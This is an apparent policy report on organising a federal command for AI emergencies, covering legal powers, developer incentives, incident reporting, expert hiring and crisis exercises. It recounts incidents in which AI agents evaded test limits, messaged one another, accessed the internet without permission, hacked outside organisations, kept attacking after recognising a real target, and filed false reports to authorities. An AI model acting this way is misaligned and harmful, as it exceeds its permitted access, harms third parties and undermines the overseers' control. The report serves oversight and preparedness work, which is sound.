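| Communications Act, section 706 | No | The government can take over facilities | Yes for network links, unclear for computers | Only in war or a threat of war |
| Federal Power Act | Limited | Yes, mainly power companies | Possibly, by cutting power | Indirectly |
| Contract terms | If the contract allows it | If the contract allows it | If the contract allows it | Only if the developer signed |
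| Warrants and court orders | Yes | Limited | Yes, for named machines | Yes, with a judge's approval |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for the state | Only to publish and report | No | Yes, if it is large enough |
| Oil spill law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

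## Would AI developers accept its direction?

Drug companies had good commercial reasons to join Operation Warp Speed. The government placed large orders with all six manufacturers before regulators had authorized any vaccine, and it gave the companies priority for scarce supplies. Under a 2005 law, the health secretary also shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits over injuries, except for willful misconduct. The companies also kept control of their science. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said he had turned down federal development money to free his scientists from bureaucracy.

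Adam Boehler recalls in the Washington Examiner's *A founding member of Operation Warp Speed’s advice to the Biden administration* (2021) that some of the operation's planners first imagined a "Manhattan Project" for vaccines, with federal control from start to finish. They dropped the idea when they realized that the leading drugmakers could create vaccines faster than any federal agency. Boehler was running a healthcare investment firm by the time he wrote this, so he may have been inclined to praise the private sector. But his reasoning applies at least as well to AI, because a command would need the willing help of the developer's own engineers.

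In an AI emergency, the government would have much less to offer companies than it had in 2020. It might ask a company to stop selling its best product, show officials how the model works, and admit its part in a disaster while prosecutors were looking for evidence. A company that refused to halt a model would keep its sales, at least until a court or a new law stopped it, whereas a drug company that refused to take part in 2020 gave up a large sale.

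### Why a company might refuse

A developer would have some reasons to cooperate. Victims could sue it, customers could leave, its own safety researchers could resign, and Congress could respond with tougher rules. But a halt could come at a very bad time for the developer, such as when it is preparing to sell stock. In its leaked stock prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

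The earlier example of a model running on three cloud hosts shows how far a company's judgment could differ from the government's. The narrow shutdown order cost $48 million and had a 70 percent chance of preventing $10 billion in harm, so it was worth giving if the alarm had at least a 0.7 percent chance of being real. Now suppose the developer pays the whole cost of the halt but expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost business. The halt is worthwhile for the company only if the chance that the alarm is real is at least

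$48 million ÷ (0.7 × $1 billion) = 6.9 percent.

If customers worth another $200 million would switch to rivals during the halt, the threshold rises to

$248 million ÷ (0.7 × $1 billion) = 35 percent.

Officials would leave the $200 million out of their calculation, because the rivals would gain most of what the developer lost. Between 0.7 and 35 percent, the government would want the halt and the company would not. The extra numbers are invented, but there will be some range where the two disagree whenever a company expects to pay for only part of the damage.

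Stopping every developer at once would remove the fear of losing customers, but it would cost far more and penalize companies whose systems were working properly.

Companies also argue that their own restraint achieves little if others carry on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. This is a serious argument against a company slowing its research on its own, but a poor reason to leave an escaped system running, because that system would be just as dangerous whatever rival companies did.

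### What the companies have promised

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is the main promise the companies have made to the government. It has four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and to keep them from hacking other systems
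- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- An outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this

President Trump called the voluntary White House AI safety accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements or penalties. Signing it also required fairly little change from the six companies. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they had already adopted several of the practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

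The larger weakness for an emergency command is that none of the four layers requires a company to halt a model when the government asks, so a company could refuse without breaking the accord. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud services, have also not signed it. Their absence matters because, in the earlier example, the cloud hosts did most of the searching and switched off most of the machines.

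In early December, the companies set deadlines for the accord. Safety teams, auditors and plans are due on December 31, and minimum standards on January 31. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance, Stan reports. None of the deadlines had arrived by December 5, so we can't yet tell whether the companies will meet them. The dates will at least make it obvious if a company hasn't hired an auditor. But hiring an auditor is weak evidence that a company would follow the auditor's directions, and much weaker evidence that it would follow a general's.

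The Justice Department might give companies some reason to keep the promises. On December 3, it issued guidance for prosecutors on judging the compliance programs of companies that build or use AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted controls on AI agents, real-time monitoring and independent testing. Prosecutors often consider such programs when deciding whether to bring charges, so a company has some incentive to build a good one before anything goes wrong.

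Employees have also made public demands. On July 28, more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signing required little of them, and they asked for future tools rather than offering to stop work. Their views still matter because a command would depend on people like them to search for copies of a model at any hour. Several safety leaders had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work.

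Company leaders then began calling for a slowdown themselves. Amodei did so in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. Sacks later accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture" through his proposed legislation. The charge is hard to prove or dismiss, because a leader who sincerely fears AI might ask for the same rules as one who wants to burden smaller rivals. Companies' voluntary actions are easier to judge, because a company gains no obvious advantage by delaying its product while its rivals keep selling theirs.

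### How quickly companies reported their failures

A company can obey an emergency order only if someone knows there is an emergency. The two best-documented incidents of 2026 show where the delays occurred. The dates come from OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Step | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organizations |
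|---|---|---|
| Models first entered outside systems | July 9 | April |
| The company recognized what had happened | July 20 | July 23–24 |
| It told the victims | By July 21 | July 27, though it could reach only two of the three |
| It told the public | July 21 | July 30 |

Both companies took much longer to notice the problem than to report it. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't grasp how significant this was. Their staff rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another way out.

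Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. A shared reporting office might have connected the two cases sooner because it would have heard from both the victim and the developer.

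Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything. It is encouraging that a company with no legal duty to search its records did so and published embarrassing results within a week. But Anthropic waited three days after identifying the incidents before notifying the victims, whereas responders in the earlier example had stopped a runaway model after 25 hours.

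The companies were slower to share details. On July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions about the break-in, and the next day the company promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI gave a short presentation at a security conference in early August and published the full report on August 26, five weeks after its first disclosure. A careful investigation takes time, and OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, conduct their own investigations. But a command would need rough answers in the first few hours, when a company's lawyers would be most reluctant to share them.

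Anthropic's account also shows how a company can be open about facts and still dispute the blame. Anthropic admitted that better monitoring could have caught the problem, but argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because it had told the models they had no internet access. One model, however, kept attacking even after it recognized that its target was real. Investigators could reasonably disagree about how much the model was at fault, but a command shouldn't need to settle that before stopping the tests.

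In October, Anthropic's disclosure of another failure led to the Super Intelligence Force's first action. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department after practice versions of the website failed to load. They filed one in May and 19 in August, after Anthropic's July review of its cybersecurity tests. In another test, an agent sent a made-up homicide report to authorities in Philadelphia, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026).

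The Force warned against "delayed notification" and told companies to disclose unauthorized behavior immediately and cooperate with law enforcement. It called this "not optional." *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes this as a more active stance by the administration.

The warning might make companies report sooner once they know about an incident. It will do less to help them notice incidents, and it could discourage them from looking. Anthropic received a public rebuke for incidents it had reported itself, while a company with worse monitoring would have had nothing to report.

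### What companies gave up

OpenAI took the steps that most disrupted its own work in response to the summer's incidents. It began stopping the tests involved on July 19, the day its security alert went off. It then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

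On August 7, OpenAI also said it would slow work on its next model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. The company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. It began releasing the model on September 3 but limited access to its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

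We can't calculate what the delay cost, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The delay also gave the company a better product. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. For a business that sells AI agents to other companies, that improvement may well have been worth a few weeks' delay.

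OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its main rival, Anthropic. On August 14, a week after OpenAI announced the Astra slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI still kept its largest training run on hold for another two weeks. Fear of rivals therefore does not always stop a company from slowing down for a few weeks, though it might prevent a longer slowdown. Freedman told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned.

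OpenAI was following its own rules when it slowed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards before development could continue at full speed. This is good evidence that a written commitment can affect a company's behavior even without a legal penalty. But within two weeks OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so a command that relied on companies' own rules would have to check the current version.

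Commercial pressure also seems to have outweighed safety concerns earlier. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman later said OpenAI would delay its stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions." The delay was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because the company still had access to private money and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at the time.

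Neither OpenAI's pauses nor Anthropic's decision to stop all its cyber tests on July 23 took a product away from paying customers. Anthropic did take its two most powerful models offline in June, but only after the Commerce Department's directive. The record suggests that developers will quickly stop internal tests and may delay a release, but it offers little evidence that they would voluntarily withdraw a model that was already making money.

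### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The clearest example of a developer refusing a government demand concerned how a model could be used, not whether to shut it down. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department that barred the use of the company's Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts.

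Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes what happened next, based on the court's opinion. On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The ban also stops contractors from using Claude for the department's work.

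Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25.

The appeals court majority in Washington emphasized Anthropic's control over its own models. Restrictions the company builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label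 Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood when that article was published on November 20, so the department could keep Claude out of its systems.

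The dispute shows that a frontier developer may accept a serious loss rather than give up a principle it has stated publicly. Anthropic would not necessarily resist a halt order, though. The Defense Department wanted it to permit more uses of its models, whereas an emergency command would want fewer, which fits much better with the company's stated concerns. Anthropic also complied with the Commerce Department's June directive. A company's response seems to depend on what officials ask for and whether they have legal authority.

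The dispute has damaged trust that would matter in an emergency. Commerce and Defense are the best general pair of departments for a loss-of-control case, but one of them has officially labeled a leading developer a security risk. Anthropic has also told investors that its policy positions could make it a target for investigations, licensing restrictions and visa actions against its staff, as Rahman (2026) reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. A company that fears this might ask its lawyers to review every answer before an engineer could speak to a military officer. Other developers have watched the case and may wonder what would happen if they said no.

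### What could a command offer?

Officials can't promise to buy a halted model the way they promised to buy vaccine doses in 2020, but they could copy other parts of that bargain. Most directly, the government could cover the developer's losses from the halt, which would remove the company's financial reason to refuse. In the example, the narrow order would cost the developer $248 million, including the loss of customers who switched to rivals. That is about an eighth of the value of the government's first order from Pfizer.

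Paying a company would be harder to defend if its carelessness had caused the emergency. An AI fund modeled on the one for oil spills could pay the developer and cloud hosts within days, then require repayment if investigators found serious negligence. Companies would have less reason to argue about fault while the machines were still running, although the offer would appeal less to a developer that already knew it was at fault.

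A liability shield could follow the same principle. It could protect a cloud host that switched off its customers' machines, but not a developer whose model had already harmed people. The vaccine shield was broader because the government wanted companies to sell the product that might cause injuries.

Developers need a separate incentive to report safety problems. American aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report within 10 days. A similar waiver for AI developers would give them a reason to search their records, which the threat of punishment alone does not. It would need a reporting deadline of hours, and it could exclude companies that had ignored earlier warnings.

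Developers' secrets may be the hardest thing for the command to get. A developer might accept laboratory scientists who had promised not to work for a rival, but object to a team drawn from the rest of the industry. After the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, companies would also want to know whether the department could keep what it learned and use it in later contract talks. The command could promise to use the information only for the emergency and return or destroy it afterward. It could also let Commerce officials deal with the developer while military officers managed the operations center. Anthropic, in particular, would probably want both promises in writing.

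## Could the command be assembled and staffed in time?

Operation Warp Speed took longer to organize than an AI emergency might allow. Twelve weeks passed between President Trump's declaration of a national emergency over Covid-19 and the agreement that set up the partnership. The delay did less harm than it might have, because companies such as Moderna were already working on vaccines.

LawAI's November 2025 study *Building AI Surge Capacity* describes seven AI crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. In each one, the government would need outside AI experts within days or weeks. The table compares the vaccine program's dates, taken from Hall and Packard, with that need and with the halt in the earlier example of an escaped model.

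| Time since the emergency began | Covid-19 vaccines | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours | No program | The machines stop in the earlier example |
| 48 hours | No program | Deadline by which Wasil and colleagues want officials to halt development and secure the weights |
| Days to weeks | No program | The government needs outside experts |
| 9–12 weeks | Trump announces the program, and the departments sign their agreement | Agencies are still hiring the experts |
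| 3–6 months | Large trials begin | The experts arrive, if agencies use the fastest hiring routes |
| 9 months | The FDA authorizes the first vaccine | Some experts are still waiting for Top Secret clearance |

The vaccine program could start within weeks of its announcement because most of its people already worked for the government. HHS had its own scientists, and the Defense Department could order officers to report for duty. A command for AI could get its operations staff the same way. But LawAI found that companies, universities and nonprofits employ most of the people who understand advanced AI, and the government can't order those people to join the command.

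### How long it takes to hire outside experts

LawAI compared federal hiring rules and identified three that suit short-term work in a crisis. All three let agencies skip the usual competition for jobs and hire people to work only when needed. Even so, hiring under these rules routinely takes three to six months.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers | The government, the lender or both | Excludes companies, and the lender can end the loan at any time |
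| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone, including company staff | The government, up to about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | The expert can't do work that regular employees do |
| "Schedule A" appointment | Depends on the category, but usually includes company staff | The government, on its normal pay scale | Some categories limit work to as little as 30 days a year |

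None of these options fits an engineer from a frontier developer perfectly. Loans are the most flexible about pay and duties, but they exclude the companies with the most relevant knowledge. Schedule A may be the best choice in a hurry, because hiring through its "critical hiring needs" category can take weeks instead of months.

Many experts would also need a security clearance. A Secret clearance generally takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. Agencies can grant an interim clearance sooner, but some then restrict the person's work so heavily that the interim clearance is of little use. Past drug use can disqualify applicants, and agencies apply the rules inconsistently. People who aren't US citizens can't get a clearance, which rules out many leading researchers working in the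 United States.

A command could avoid some of this delay by keeping its technical work unclassified where possible. Engineers searching commercial computers for a commercial model might not need security clearances, but they would if the search relied on foreign intelligence or the model had reached a military network.

Pay is a smaller problem in a short crisis. The best-paid researchers earn millions of dollars a year, far more than any federal salary, but they might accept lower pay for a few weeks. The rules also sometimes let their employers make up the difference.

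Conflicts of interest are harder to solve. Many AI researchers own shares or stock options in their companies. An engineer with shares in one developer could profit from a decision to halt a rival's model, and few people would sell their holdings for three weeks of government work. Agencies can appoint someone as a "special government employee", who can work up to 130 days a year under looser conflict rules. They can also bar that person from certain decisions.

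Operation Warp Speed hired its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, as a contractor on a salary of $1 so that the ethics rules for federal employees wouldn't force him to sell his shares in GlaxoSmithKline, one of the vaccine makers. Democrats in Congress objected. An AI command that did the same would probably face stronger objections, since its advisers might recommend shutting down a competitor of a company whose shares they own.

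Even with all of this settled, employers might not release their staff. A university that had agreed to lend a specialist could back out when the crisis came, because it would need that specialist too. New arrivals would then wait for building passes, computers and access to files, which normally takes a few weeks.

### Contracts and a reserve corps

Hiring a company can be faster than hiring its employees one by one. LawAI recommends standing contracts under which an agency agrees on terms with several suppliers in advance and orders work as needed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has long prepared for disasters this way. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, but each later order takes weeks, or at most a month or two. That is still too slow for responding to an escaped model unless some of the experts are already on retainer.

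The "other transaction agreements" that Operation Warp Speed relied on most may not help here. They are mainly for research and prototypes, which included vaccine development but probably would not include bringing in engineers for a month. The Commerce Department also lacks general authority to use these agreements, though Defense, Energy and Homeland Security have it. In a command led by Commerce and Defense, Defense would have to sign them, as it did for many of the vaccine orders.

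Contractors can't make the government's decisions, either. They could tell the command which machines a model was running on, but a federal official would have to decide whether to order a shutdown. That official would need staff who understood the advice well enough to question it, so the government can't buy all its expertise from outside.

LawAI's most ambitious recommendation is a national AI reserve corps. Experts from companies, universities and nonprofits would join in peacetime, get security clearances and return to their regular jobs. When the government called them up, they would serve as special government employees, with job protection similar to that of military reservists. They would train together perhaps twice a year, possibly alongside major AI conferences that many of them already attend.

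The study suggests housing the corps in the White House, Energy, Homeland Security, or the Commerce agency that contains CAISI. Some researchers at frontier developers said they would be less willing to work for a program run by Homeland Security because of its bureaucracy and their objections to its work. Commerce would fit best with a command led by Commerce and Defense, but LawAI doubts that CAISI has the resources or crisis experience to run the corps.

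LawAI also recommends that agencies list the AI experts they already employ, speed up clearances, create a hiring route for AI emergencies, and train the officials who do the hiring. The list would be the easiest to start with. Agencies could make it within months without a new law, and it would show how many reservists they needed.

A reserve corps would remove most of the delay, but many of its members might become unavailable for the same reason. Suppose a command needs 20 specialists and has 40 reservists, each with an independent 60 percent chance of being free. The chance of getting at least 20 is about 93 percent. If 15 of the 40 work for the developer whose model has escaped and have to stay there to help, the chance of getting 20 from the remaining 25 is about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic because a few companies employ so many of the experts.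 The corps would therefore need to limit how many members come from any one company and to have more members than the average crisis requires.

Reservists would be most useful for checking what the developer's engineers told the government and for helping cloud hosts that had never dealt with such a system.

### What officials can settle beforehand

Much of the other preparation costs very little. The president could name a lead agency or agencies for each type of emergency in a short public document. HHS could lead on a biological attack, CISA and the FBI on a cyberattack, and Commerce and Defense on loss of control. The document would also need to specify who decides when officials disagree about the type of emergency.

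Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* shows what can go wrong without such a document. Australia's emergency system assigns a minister and department to each hazard it lists, but it does not list AI. Officials would probably treat an AI crisis as a cyber incident, which the system defines as an event affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of data or computers. A chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon would affect none of these. The cyber officials in charge might call the wrong people and follow the wrong instructions.

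This is a reasonable objection to starting every American response with the existing cyber coordination group. The group would need someone from HHS as well as CAISI on the first call.

Open Forum also argues that AI developers and data center operators should meet a country's emergency officials before a crisis and learn what those officials might ask them to do, such as restrict a model or isolate part of a network. Officials should agree on who can authorize each step and what other services it might interrupt. The United States could start with a list of names and phone numbers at each developer and cloud host, which someone would have to test every month because people change jobs.

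### China's plan

China has gone further than most countries in putting AI into its emergency plans. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, its standards committee issued separate, more detailed guidelines for generative AI services, which sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels and describe a four-phase response.

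*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) examines these phases and suggests additions. It is a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*.

| Phase | What the guidelines ask of AI companies | What Zhang and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Prepare before an emergency | Safeguards that tighten as models become more dangerous, and direct channels for reporting to the government |
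| Monitoring and early warning | Monitor services continuously | Checks by officials and compute providers for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly | Suspending access to dangerous models, including inside the company |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Review their own response | Investigations that don't assign blame, and rehearsals of past incidents and near misses |

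The four phases come from China's general emergency law, so local officials already know them from floods and epidemics. In that wider system, the severity of an incident helps determine which level of government takes charge, which saves time because nobody has to invent a chain of command. This arrangement works less well for an AI model running in several provinces at once or abroad.

China may be, on paper, the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, as Open Forum says, but the plan does little more than add AI to a list of hazards. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for emergencies underdeveloped, and note that its AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Their main proposal would also do more for prevention and monitoring than for response. It would require developers to say in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger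 which safeguards.

China's system faced a mild test in early 2026, after an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw had spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. A government database of software flaws carried a warning about it in February. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that the agent might delete emails and important business data after misunderstanding an instruction. Regulators then restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. They acted within weeks, which was fast enough for a product that people had chosen to install. The episode is weak evidence of how quickly China could stop a system that was spreading by itself.

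The United States could copy just the severity scale. The lowest level might require a developer to phone a duty officer, and the highest might require Commerce and Defense to assemble their joint staff. Officials would then not have to debate the basic response for each incident.

### What crisis exercises can test

RAND has published the largest set of AI crisis exercises, which it calls "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work. Over about a year, RAND researchers ran 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, according to Girven. The sessions took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session.

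*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Participants play the president's senior national security advisers. They discuss what the attack means for the country, compare possible responses and recommend one to the president.

In another report from the series, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used a biological scenario, Viral Uplift, to work out what the government would need. They propose better surveillance for new diseases, monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and more intelligence work, and they wrote playbooks that explain how to use them. Playbooks are a useful product for an exercise because a new command could start using them on its first day.

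European governments have tried similar sessions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND designed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

In the United States, CISA has focused on working with companies. In June 2024, it brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident. It held a second exercise in San Francisco that September. The exercises helped CISA write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents on a voluntary basis.

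Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI companies are also making their own plans for crises, including a public backlash against AI. A company that practices without government officials could rehearse a response that depends on those officials doing something they have no plan to do.

Discussion exercises can show whether senior officials understand their choices and agree on who should make them, but not whether the response would work. Officials would still not know whether a cloud host answers its emergency line at 3 a.m. or how long its engineers take to trace a customer's machines. The 12-hour search time in the earlier example is a guess. A command could check it by planting a harmless test program on rented computers and timing how long each host takes to find it.

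Regular practice matters even more for a reserve corps. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination because their members come from different institutions and have rarely worked together. The vaccine program had similar trouble at first, even with full-time staff. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they had to give the same information to several agencies and sometimes didn't know who in the government was making decisions. Coordination improved over time, but an AI command might not have months to improve its own.

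Exercises also help only if someone fixes the problems they expose. In 2019, HHS led a large exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. It exposed shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which agency was in charge. Covid-19 arrived a few months later, before the government had solved either problem.

### Could a command formed afterward help in a slow crisis?

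Whether 12 weeks is too long depends mainly on how fast the harm grows. If a crisis did the same amount of damage every day for two years, only about 12 percent of the damage would occur during the 12 weeks it took to organize the command. But if an AI system doubled the number of computers it controlled every week, it would control about 4,000 (2¹²) times as many by the time the command was ready.

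Part of one LawAI scenario unfolds slowly enough for a command to be assembled. Power grid operators discover that an AI system defending their networks may contain a hidden fault planted by a foreign government. They can't immediately switch it off without disrupting the grid, but leaving it on might help the attackers. The operators would need expert advice within days. Replacing the system across the country and checking other utilities for the same fault could take much longer, and a command formed after the discovery could organize that work. Much like the vaccine program, the work would have a clear goal, many sites to visit and equipment to buy.

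A command could also arrive in time to produce vaccines after a biological attack, or to help thousands of organizations install patches after a cyberattack. After a theft of model weights, it would arrive too late to prevent copying, but it could still help other developers protect their models. In all these cases, existing agencies would have to handle the first weeks without it.

A slow crisis creates a different staffing problem, because borrowed staff eventually return to their regular jobs. In January 2022, just after the vaccine command closed, GAO reported that HHS had assessed its staffing in seven areas of the command's work but had no strategy for filling the gaps in four. In supply, production and distribution, HHS lacked people with the necessary skills, including in logistics and communication. It signed a contract in October 2021 to bring some in, but by December 1 they had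 not arrived and HHS had not taken over any of that area's work.

HHS rejected GAO's recommendation on workforce needs, but it and the Defense Department had arranged for the military to keep helping with purchasing until at least September 2023. They had also planned a sensible handover, in which defense staff would do each job for about a month while training their replacements, then stay to assist as the replacements took over. That plan works only if the replacements have already been hired. An AI command that expected to last more than a few months should therefore start recruiting permanent staff in its first weeks, since hiring could easily take half a year.

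Some AI emergencies may never clearly end. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents could become a persistent feature of life as companies build AI agents into more of the economy. A temporary command would suit that situation badly, because the military would either keep its officers there indefinitely or withdraw them after each incident and have to rebuild the command for the next one. The government would do better to hire a permanent response staff and call in military planners and reservists only for incidents the staff couldn't handle.
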